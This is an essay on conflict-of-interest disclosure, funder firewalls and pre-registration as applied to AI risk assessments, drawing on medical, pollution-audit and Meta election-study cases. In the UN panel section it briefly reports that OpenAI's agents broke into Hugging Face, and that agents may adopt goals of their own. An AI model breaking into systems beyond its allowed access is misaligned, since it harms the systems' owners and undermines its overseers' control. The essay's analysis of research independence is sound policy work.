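Medical journals have the most detailed disclosure rules. Many follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) ask authors to report their own ties, the sponsor's part in the study and how much of the data they could see.

Financial ties are the easiest to identify: jobs, consulting, shares or options, speaking fees, patents and paid expert testimony. Friendships, rivalries and strong beliefs can also count. According to the European Association of Science Editors' *Declaration of competing interests*, the ICMJE's form covers the past 36 months for most ties. It sets no time limit for support for the study itself. A researcher who left an AI developer four years ago and sold her shares at once would therefore have nothing to report.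 But the form defines relevance broadly. Someone writing about the prevalence of high blood pressure must list ties to any company that makes drugs for it, even if the paper mentions no drug. By the same logic, a paper on catastrophic risk from AI should list any ties to major AI developers.

The authors must also name the sponsor and explain its role in designing the study, collecting and analysing the data, and writing the report. They must mention any restrictions on publication, or state that there were none. Under this rule, the glyphosate review of 2000 would have had to explain what Monsanto's employees wrote, not just thank them for their support. The ICMJE also tells authors to avoid agreements that let a sponsor limit their access to data or their freedom to publish, and journals may ask to see such agreements in confidence.

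The disclosure rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) have gaps. The form has no column for amounts, so a $500 lecture fee can look much like $5 million in shares. Deliberately hiding a tie counts as misconduct, but someone has to discover it first. The ICMJE also has no authority to enforce its rules at the many non-member journals that use them. In social media research, most papers with company ties did not declare them.

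When a developer's own staff write a risk report, readers can already see the main conflict of interest from the company's name on the cover. They would learn much more from a statement of the sponsor's role, such as whether lawyers edited the draft or whether the executive in charge of the launch approved it.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice more biased. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, they divided 146 Carnegie Mellon University students into advisers and estimators and asked them to estimate how much money was in six jars. Advisers could handle each jar, but not open it, before advising the estimators.

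AcaWiki's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* summarizes an experiment in which estimators earned more if they guessed accurately, while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if the estimators guessed high. Estimators who were told about this conflict guessed higher than those who weren't, so disclosure shifted their guesses further in the advisers' favor.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. People don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the bias, and advisers exaggerate more once they have disclosed it. Suppose someone is estimating the value of the coins in a jar that holds $18, and their adviser benefits from a high guess. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $21, and the estimator takes off $1 and guesses $20. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $25, and the estimator takes off $3 and guesses $22. The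 estimator is more sceptical but ends up further from the truth. Disclosure helps only if it increases people's discount by more than it increases the adviser's exaggeration.

*Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes two motives for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect people to discount their advice, so they exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel that they have done their duty by disclosing the conflict, which psychologists call moral licensing. Moore said that participants "felt less responsibility to provide unbiased advice, not more."

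Disclosing an AI developer's interest in the result could likewise lead its analyst to choose slightly lower inputs for the risk calculation.

The experiment may exaggerate this danger. The advisers were students with no professional reputation to protect, whereas scientists publish under their own names and expect critics to read their work. The advisers also could not refuse the conflict of interest. A disclosure rule gives scientists who can turn down a company's grant some reason to do so, because people may trust a researcher with nothing to declare. This helps less with a developer's employees, who would have to resign to avoid the conflict.

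In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that disclosure backfired when people did not discount the advice enough, and that showing them biased and unbiased advice side by side helped. In his doctoral dissertation, Cain adds that even information people know to be useless can keep influencing them. A reader who has seen a developer's estimate of 1 in 200,000 may therefore find it hard to ignore. Printing an independent estimate next to it would probably help more than a warning, if anyone outside the company had enough data to make one.

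### Do readers discount sponsored research?

Trials with doctors have produced mixed findings. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, 206 assessed a study summary that disclosed industry funding and 187 assessed one that did not. The two groups gave almost the same average credibility ratings, 4.64 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. The reported outcome had a larger effect. Summaries reporting a positive outcome scored 4.29 for credibility, compared with 5.10 for those reporting a negative one, and disclosing the funding did not change this gap.

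The psychiatrists were therefore sceptical of favourable results, whoever had paid for the trial. They may have assumed that a company was behind any such trial, and so learned nothing new from the disclosure. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial among general practitioners, also found no evidence that disclosure greatly affected their confidence in a study's conclusions, though a smaller effect is possible.

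Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, found the opposite. They gave hospital clinicians descriptions of a fictional antidepressant study whose lead researcher had either no conflicts of interest or several. Clinicians who read about the conflicts rated the study 11 points lower on a credibility scale, a drop of about 31%, and their odds of recommending the drug were 84% lower. If half of the clinicians who read about no conflicts would have recommended it, that would imply that about 14% of the others would, with a margin of error from 3% to 47%.

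The amount of detail may explain the difference, because a line naming the funder is easier to ignore than a description of several ties held by the person in charge. If so, a developer that wants to appear open without alarming anyone has reason to prefer a short, standard sentence.

None of these trials shows how much the doctors should have discounted the research. Ignoring every sponsored study would be a mistake too, since most independent trials of biologic drugs also found a benefit. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* reported that no known systematic review had quantified the risk of bias from financial and other conflicts of interest. Cochrane's figures now give readers of drug trials a rough idea of that risk, but a disclosure in AI risk research only gives readers a reason to be careful, without indicating how much caution they need.

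### What Open Payments changed

Researchers who report their own ties will miss some of them, so the United States also requires payers to report. Under a federal law known as the Sunshine Act, manufacturers of drugs and medical devices must report certain payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. The government publishes this information in a searchable database called Open Payments.

Publishing the payments does not seem to have reduced them much. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises several studies of disclosure laws. Guo and colleagues found that the federal law had little effect on the average payment, but that companies began to pay more money to fewer doctors. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that in states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Perhaps doctors will give up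 a free lunch to stay out of a public database, but not a large consulting contract. Disclosure would then remove the smallest conflicts, which probably matter least.

Guo and Sriram found that a disclosure law in Massachusetts led doctors to write fewer prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for cheap generics as well as branded drugs. If the law had only weakened the influence of companies selling branded drugs, some patients would probably have switched to generics. Doctors may instead have become more cautious about prescribing these drugs at all, which could have helped some patients and harmed others.

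The American Psychiatric Association's experience also suggests that financial ties can persist despite a policy meant to control them. The association adopted new rules on conflicts of interest before revising its manual of mental disorders. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, reports that nearly 70% of the task force for the new edition had financial ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the previous one. Better reporting may account for part of the increase.

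A public database is still useful because outsiders can check researchers' declarations against it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues had no such database for technology companies and had to piece together researchers' ties to them. If AI developers had to publish their payments and gifts of computing time to outside researchers, anyone could check a declaration in minutes.

### The philosophers' open letter

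Philosophers write about central questions of acceptable risk, such as how to weigh an AI model's benefits against its dangers and whose interests should count. In the summer of 2026, the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender asked philosophy journals in a letter to make authors disclose their ties to industry. They argue in *Time for Philosophy’s COI Policies to Grow Up* that their field has almost no norms for such disclosure, although technology companies now pay for labs, fellowships and consulting in AI ethics. About 170 people had signed the letter when they published the essay.

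The letter's list of ties, reprinted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, suits AI research better than the medical list in some ways. It includes unpaid consulting, close personal relationships with a company's employees, and free access to data or models.

It matters who paid for a philosophical argument, even though readers can judge the argument for themselves. Victor Kumar, a critic of the letter who describes himself as enthusiastic about AI, explains why in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*. A funded philosopher may choose convenient questions, or spend pages on weak objections and a few sentences on strong ones. For example, a paper could contain only true statements and still describe at length the patients a new AI model might save, while hardly mentioning the people who would bear its risks without having agreed to them.

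Kumar accepts disclosure but thinks the letter focuses on the wrong bias. He argues that most work in AI ethics criticises AI, partly because journals are more likely to publish criticism and funders want problems to study. He also thinks academics dislike AI because it disrupts their teaching and threatens their status. In his view, a few philosophers with industry money would make the literature more balanced. Callender replies that a minority can do great damage, and points out that public and nonprofit money paid for most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer and that a handful of scientists had a huge effect on climate denial.

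Both could be right, because Kumar is counting papers and Callender is thinking about their influence. A developer that wants to justify a release needs only one respectable argument, however many philosophers disagree. But Kumar's point about careers shows a limit of disclosure, because a form can list a grant from Google much more easily than a researcher's wish to please colleagues.

Other critics asked how far the duty to disclose would extend. Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, doubted he could work out who had sponsored 20 years of his conference trips, and warned that people could misuse such records. O'Connor answered that disclosure policies usually cover travel, and Callender pointed out that drug companies used to fly doctors to the Bahamas. Lin also asked whether reviewers and editors should disclose their ties. The ICMJE already requires them to, and tells them to step aside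 if a tie could bias their decision.

Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, asked whether journals might later refuse papers with industry funding. Callender said the letter was only a request for transparency, though he thinks cutting ties is justified in special cases such as tobacco. Kumar still fears that philosophers will use disclosures to identify and shun colleagues. Such shunning could also make disclosure less effective, since researchers who expect punishment for admitting a tie have a reason to hide it.

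### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN's *FAQ* says members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Some members' ties to AI developers are already public knowledge. CTV News reported in *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* that the members include a senior director at Google DeepMind and a research scientist at Microsoft.

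The UN Scientific Panel on AI named its donors in its preliminary report, released in July 2026: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. But according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, the report omitted the size and conditions of the donations and contained no declarations of interests by individual members. They did not regard this as evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They wanted the panel to publish full declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database, and to set up a committee that could make members step back from particular decisions. They disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and their publisher disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network.

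On September 21, the panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed." It also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Acknowledging a conflict of interest is not an admission of bias, and the UN panel's rules assume that some members will have conflicts. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed members' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including stepping back from some of the work. Kahl considers this a good example of managing conflicts. But people who read only the July report could not see what members had declared, so they had to trust the UN's assessment.

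A tie to a donor who also financed an AI company is less direct than a salary from that company, and would not by itself show that money had influenced the brief. The panel also criticized OpenAI. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) said that the immediate lesson was a failure of basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own. OpenAI's backers are unlikely to have wanted these conclusions, but donors who pay for research on the dangers of AI might welcome an alarming report.

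Kahl also describes how several institutions can each check an expert's interests without anyone considering those interests together. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is also on the advisory board of a British programme that funds AI safety research. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The British government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about what interests board members had declared. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio.

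### A model disclosure

A disclosure for a lab-affiliated analysis should cover some ties that the medical rules do not mention. Free computing time can be worth as much as a grant. Access to an unreleased model can matter more than either, because a researcher who loses it may be unable to continue the research. The disclosure should also cover job offers, which are missing from both the ICMJE's examples and those in the philosophers' letter. Someone who hopes to join a developer next year has a stronger reason to please it than someone who left two years ago. The disclosure should also state amounts, at least in broad ranges.

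The example disclosure below is for an imaginary study by Allen, Baker and Chen of whether Developer X's new model is safe enough to release. The disclosure covers the past three years.

| Tie | Statement |
|---|---|
| Salary | Developer X employs Allen full-time. Allen's manager is also responsible for launching the model. |
| Equity | Allen holds shares and options in Developer X worth $1 million to $2 million. Baker and Chen hold no shares in any AI developer. |
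| Grants | Developer X is giving Baker's university $400,000 over two years, which pays half of Baker's salary. It will decide in March whether to renew the grant. |
| Computing credits | Developer X gave Baker $60,000 of free computing time for this study. |
| Model access | Allen and Baker used a version of the model that is not available to the public. Developer X can withdraw Baker's access at any time. Chen saw only the test results. |
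| Recent jobs | Chen worked for Developer X until 18 months ago and still has a confidentiality agreement with it. |
| Pending job offers | Baker is discussing a job with Developer X. Chen has an offer from a competitor, Developer Y. |
| Developer's role | Developer X proposed the question and chose which version of the model to test. Its lawyers read the draft and asked for two cuts, which the authors made. It could delay publication by 60 days but could not prevent it. |

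## Do firewalls between funder and researcher work?

A firewall is a rule or body that stops a funder from choosing the researchers, steering the analysis or blocking publication. It reduces the funder's power over the research, while disclosure only warns readers about that power. The size of the reduction depends on who chooses the researchers, who pays them, who holds the data and who can stop publication. Researchers working behind good firewalls have produced findings that the paying companies disliked. A bad firewall let tobacco executives commission the research they wanted under a respectable name.

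### Two institutes that took industry money

Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit that studies how vehicle emissions affect health. Both have an interest in the findings, since carmakers have to pay for cleaner engines and the EPA has to defend its rules. Committees of outside scientists choose the studies and review them.

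The institute's best-known work began with a dispute over data. Harvard's Six Cities study had followed more than 8,000 adults and 14,000 children for 14 to 16 years. Together with a larger American Cancer Society study, it linked fine particles in the air to earlier death, and the two studies became the scientific basis for new air pollution standards in 1997. That year, protesters in white lab coats held up signs to demand that Harvard release its data. The industry-backed group Citizens for a Sound Economy employed them, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds*. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality.

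DieselNet reports that the EPA, Congress and industry then asked the institute to re-examine both studies. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, by Krewski, Burnett and colleagues, audited a sample of the original records, recalculated the published results, and then tested whether those results held up under other statistical models. In 2000 it confirmed the original findings without exposing anyone's private records.

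Vehicle makers helped pay for this institute, and they are unlikely to have wanted that answer. Other findings also went against their interests. Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a 2010 review that found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse, and a newer study that found national limits on exhaust fumes had probably reduced harm to newborns. An institute that presents itself as impartial would naturally choose such examples for its annual report, but the sponsors did not prevent any of these findings.

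In a hostile commentary, Fox News complained that the reanalysis ignored diet and genetics. It also objected that volunteers had gathered the American Cancer Society's data, which implausibly showed no difference in death rates between people who exercised heavily and people who didn't exercise. These complaints are about the evidence, not about who paid for the reanalysis. Even a new team that corrects the calculations can't make old questionnaires more accurate. Critics who wanted the raw data still didn't have it, so they had to trust Krewski's team instead of Harvard's.

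The institute's funding is now less balanced than its reputation suggests. In the year to June 2025, industry gave $5.3 million, about the same as the year before. The EPA's grants for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while its contracts for energy research rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million. The EPA supplied more than half of the institute's total income, but a much smaller share of the income for its core work on air pollution. The institute also spent $2.5 million more than it received.

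Its supporters now include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute. It thanked 21 peer reviewers for helping its energy programme in 2025, including one employee from each of these two sponsors. A strict firewall would keep sponsors' staff out of peer review, although two reviewers cannot control a programme and may know things about oil wells that professors don't.

Three cigarette companies, Philip Morris, RJ Reynolds and Lorillard, created the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988 with the stated mission of funding objective, high-quality research. *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996) compared the center's two ways of awarding money. Scientists reviewed the proposals for some projects, while tobacco executives made the awards for others, called "special-reviewed." The special-reviewed projects were more likely to concern second-hand smoke and to support the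 industry's position, and the companies more often used them to argue against restrictions on smoking in public places.

The same companies paid for both kinds of project, so the source of the money cannot explain the difference, and it matters who picks the projects. But the peer-reviewed projects also helped the industry. The paper suggests that they gave the center credibility and drew attention to other indoor pollutants, much as Coca-Cola's research on exercise drew attention away from sugar. TobaccoTactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)* quotes the founders' aim of expanding interest "beyond the misplaced emphasis" on tobacco smoke. A funder that sets a programme's subject can benefit from the research without influencing any grant decisions.

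The center closed in 1998. Unlike the Health Effects Institute, which has the EPA as a sponsor, it had no sponsor with an interest in the opposite answer. Its executives had also kept a way to bypass the scientific reviewers.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

Researchers can seldom test a firewall by experiment, but a team did so in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to file a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. A factory could buy a report for $200 to $300, less than the measurements cost, so some auditors evidently didn't take them. This happened even though the regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could remove those who cheated, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

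For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly twice the usual price and enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched theirs. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

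Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a factory met the pollution limit 29% of the time, often with a reading just below it. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The factories' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator could now believe the reports and punish those factories.

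In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems and found that the same firms shaded their reports for factories that hired them but were more truthful about the others. So the improvement did not come only from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment introduced all the changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a factory can still bribe a well-paid auditor. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even when somebody checks the work. And an auditor assigned at random will still do a poor job if the fee doesn't cover the cost of a proper audit. The experiment lasted only two years, and about 30% of the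 factories filed no audit under either system. The researchers had also raised the money for the central pool, so a permanent scheme would need another source of money, perhaps a levy on the factories.

The method suits pollution because a second person can measure emissions from the same chimney ten days later. Another team can likewise repeat parts of an AI risk assessment, such as a test of how often a model's safeguards fail or a trial of how much the model helps beginners in a laboratory. But nobody can back-check an estimate that terrorists will attempt one biological attack every 11 years rather than every five.

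### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accepted an unusually strong firewall for research on how its platforms affected the 2020 US election. Its researchers approached two professors, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who led a core team that included 15 other academics. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* sets out the terms. The academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not censor the findings. Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money from the company.

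The first four papers came out in July 2023. For three of them, the team altered consenting users' feeds for about three months, for example by showing the newest posts first instead of those picked by Facebook's algorithm. This greatly changed what people saw but had little effect on their political attitudes. A later paper, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), compared users who were paid $150 to leave one of the platforms for the six weeks before the election with users who were paid $25 to leave for one week. Leaving had almost no effect on polarisation or turnout.

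These results suited Meta. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence." Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation, though hardly anyone had claimed that they did so alone. The academics disagreed with Clegg's reading of the results, according to Tech Policy Press, and the journal *Science* also objected. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

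#### The observer's verdict

The project had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who attended more than 500 hours of meetings and read the drafts and emails. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that other companies and universities should not copy the arrangement because it was "independence by permission." He explains his reasoning in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

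The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They could check the code, or watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who follows whom and understood that Meta had refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data, because another team on the project had a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

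Meta's researchers also influenced the order of the papers by recommending that the experiments be finished first, and they told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to show large effects. There were good reasons for this order, since experiments are quick to analyse and editors at top journals like them. But the first headlines about the 17-paper project said that Facebook was not to blame. Meta also refused to let the academics design and test new versions of the platform that might have reduced polarisation.

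Columbia Journalism Review reported that, according to Wagner and several of the researchers, Meta supplied virtually all the data they requested and did not try to influence the research. This is compatible with Wagner's criticisms, because academics can only request data they know about.

#### The dispute over significance

Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook might have reduced votes for Donald Trump. They counted a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, as if 1.3% of participants had switched from Trump to Biden. If Facebook had no effect on votes, chance would produce a difference at least this large only 1.5% of the time. Most researchers would call that significant, because the usual cut-off is 5%.

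But the team was testing eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. If neither platform affected any of them and the 16 tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one result passing the usual significance test by luck. The team therefore adjusted for the number of tests, which raised the figure for the Trump vote from 1.5% to 7.6%. This was above their 5% cut-off, so they reported that the effect fell short of statistical significance.

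Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast strict tests like this one with the looser standards Meta applied to good news. The company's researchers had accepted a cut-off of 10% for a benefit to users' well-being and the ordinary 5% for an increase in voter turnout. The estimated effect of Facebook on votes in 2020 meets either cut-off.

The academics have the stronger argument about their own paper. They had a good reason for the adjustment, chose it before they had the data, and mentioned the possible effect on Trump's vote in the paper's summary. The objection is stronger against Meta's publications as a whole, because a firewall around one project doesn't cover the company's other papers.

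#### The changes to the news feed

A more serious problem emerged in 2024. One of the first four papers, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, had compared Facebook's algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first, in an experiment that ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Users with the algorithm saw 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that it protects people from misinformation. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the news feed around the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess's paper did not report them.

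Using another Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election and recovered the following March. As a rough illustration, suppose that people with the newest-first feed saw 100 untrustworthy posts and people with the algorithm saw 59. If the emergency changes had cut the second number by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78. That is 22% fewer than the newest-first feed, rather than 41% fewer.

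The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the emergency period only partly overlapped with the experiment and the two papers defined untrustworthy content differently. The original authors replied that they had compared the newest-first feed only with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their conclusions stood.

Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to improve the study's results, and it had an obvious public reason to make them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they call the changes "secret." Courthouse News reports in *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* that Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly, although the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming, but the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are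 still not public.

In Gujarat, the engineering colleges visited factories unannounced, so a factory could not clean up for the day. In the Facebook experiment, the academics controlled the analysis, the text and the decision to publish, but Meta controlled the product they were measuring and could change it during the study. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the platforms have changed too much since 2020 for outsiders to check the results by repeating the experiment. An AI developer could create the same problem by updating a model or its safeguards during an outside study, even if it did not intend to mislead anyone.

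### Pooled funds for AI research

AI developers have also put money into a common fund. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, mainly to pay outside researchers to develop tests for advanced models. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, was to run it with advice from a committee that included independent experts and people from AI companies. The table compares this plan and a developer's own risk team with the three firewalls that worked at least partly.

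| Arrangement | Who chooses the researchers | Who pays | Who holds the data | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Committees of outside scientists | The EPA and industry | Mostly the researchers | The institute, not its sponsors |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool | The auditors, with back-checks by engineering colleges | Not the factory, because auditors also report to the regulator |
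| Meta election studies | Two professors whom Meta had approached | Meta, though the academics were unpaid | Meta | Not Meta, though it could reject designs |
| AI Safety Fund, as announced | An outside administrator, with some advice from company experts | Developers and philanthropists | Developers, for unreleased models | Depends on the terms of the grant and of access |
| Developer's own risk team | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |

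A pool makes a researcher less dependent on any one company. If four developers contribute equally, a study that embarrasses one offends the source of only a quarter of the money. But a study concluding that all of today's leading models are too dangerous to release would offend all four. The Center for Indoor Air Research was also a pool, and its three sponsors had the same interest in the answer. An AI fund needs at least one large contributor that does not gain from a reassuring result. This could be a government, or philanthropists who have not invested in AI companies.

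The fund should also give sponsors no other way to direct a grant. Its outside scientists should choose the research topics as well as which applicants to fund. Otherwise the fund might pay for excellent work on how to test models and none on whether companies should release them. Contributors should commit their money for several years. The EPA's air pollution grants to the Health Effects Institute fell by almost half in one year, and a fund that has to ask developers for money every year will find it hard to back a study that angers them.

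Pooled funding does not solve the problem of access. A researcher with a grant from a fully independent fund still has to ask a developer for access to its unreleased models or records of misuse, and the developer can refuse or set conditions.

### Risk teams inside AI developers

A developer's own risk team fails all four tests in the table, and no internal rule can fully change that. But some risk teams can be more separate than others from the people who want to launch the product.

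Reporting lines are the easiest part to change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer sign off on the risk report, so the person who runs the business also judges the evidence against a launch. Banking rules are stricter. The US Federal Reserve requires a large bank's chief risk officer to report to a board committee as well as to the chief executive, and requires the officer's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. An AI developer could let a board committee appoint and dismiss the head of its risk team, and send the team's estimates to that committee before any product manager comments on them. At TEPCO, engineers who reported directly to the board might have got their tsunami estimate past the manager who shelved it. But directors also want the company to prosper, so this kind of firewall protects analysts from the pressure of a launch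 deadline better than from pressure to serve the company's interests.

It is harder to build a firewall around pay. A risk analyst who holds $1.5 million in company shares would lose $30,000 if they recommended delaying a model and the delay lowered the share price by 2%. Paying risk staff in cash would remove this incentive to avoid recommending delays, but in the experiments by Moore and colleagues, advisers paid a flat fee were also biased towards their clients.

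The Gujarat results suggest paying for accuracy where somebody can check it. Before outside testers begin, the risk team could predict how often the testers will get past the model's safeguards. If the team predicted 2% and the testers succeeded 6% of the time, the team would lose its bonus. Someone outside the team would have to choose what it predicts, since it could otherwise pick easy questions. The scheme couldn't cover the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody can score that estimate in time to pay a bonus.

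Companies can also use shares to silence people who leave. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from such promises.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists at technology companies generally work under broad confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish their papers. Some review is necessary, because a paper on biological weapons could contain instructions for making one. The Meta project shows that a company can limit its veto by listing the permitted grounds in advance, but also that it can use a reasonable ground to serve other interests. Wagner thought that Meta resisted close study of what people wrote in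 their posts partly to protect users' privacy and partly because it feared bad publicity. An AI developer that blocks a paper for security reasons could have equally mixed motives, so someone who does not answer to the developer's managers should rule on disputes.

When these protections fail, employees can go to the authorities. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law would help an analyst whose managers had buried an alarming test result, but it would do less for one whose managers had cut a risk estimate tenfold by slightly lowering every input, because no single change would look like a danger to report. Wagner wants broader legal protection for researchers at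 social media companies, so that they can share more data and speak more openly about how the company works. With that freedom, an AI analyst could tell outsiders about the original estimate without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

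## Can pre-registration stop a developer choosing the answer it wants?

Pre-registration means entering a study's questions, methods and decision rules in a dated public record before anyone knows the results. If a developer's managers later persuade an analyst to lower an input or drop a test, outsiders can see the change by comparing the report with the record. Registration works well against changes that researchers make after seeing their results, but does much less about a plan that favoured the developer from the beginning.

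### Registered reports and blinded analysis

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. It could measure ten skills and report only those on which the model made no difference. If it has registered one skill as the main outcome, readers will notice if it reports a different one instead. But nobody has to approve an ordinary registration, so the developer could register a test too short to show the model's effect, such as one that lasts an afternoon.

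A registered report adds a journal's approval to pre-registration. Researchers send their plan to a journal before they collect any data, and reviewers can ask for a longer trial while there is still time to run one. If the journal accepts the plan, it agrees to publish the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow it.

Blinded analysis helps with choices that nobody foresaw. If some participants fall ill or break the rules, for example, the analysts have to decide whether to count them. A colleague can hide which participants used the model until the analysts have made all such decisions, so they don't know which choice suits the company. The team that reanalysed Study 329, an antidepressant trial, recoded its side effects this way.

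| Choice | Registration | Registered report | Blinded analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcome to emphasise | Readers can spot a switch | Readers and reviewers can spot a switch | Analysts choose without knowing which outcome looks best |
| How to handle odd data | Fixed, if the plan foresaw the problem | Fixed, if the plan foresaw the problem | Analysts decide without knowing whom it helps |
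| Whether to publish | Readers know that a result is missing | The journal has already agreed to publish | No effect |
| A weak design | Readers can see it | Reviewers can demand a better one | No effect |

### Outcome switching and the heart trials

Medical researchers call it outcome switching when a paper emphasises a different outcome from the one planned, as the 2001 article on Study 329 did. If a trial measures enough outcomes, even a useless drug will often seem to improve at least one of them.

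*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Researchers had registered all 25 later trials before publication, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit.

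Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If their researchers had been free to present that as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 trials, or 56%, would have looked successful, almost the same share as before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin also checked other explanations for the drop in successful trials. Placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods, and companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, so neither a change in placebo use nor a loss of industry support can explain it.

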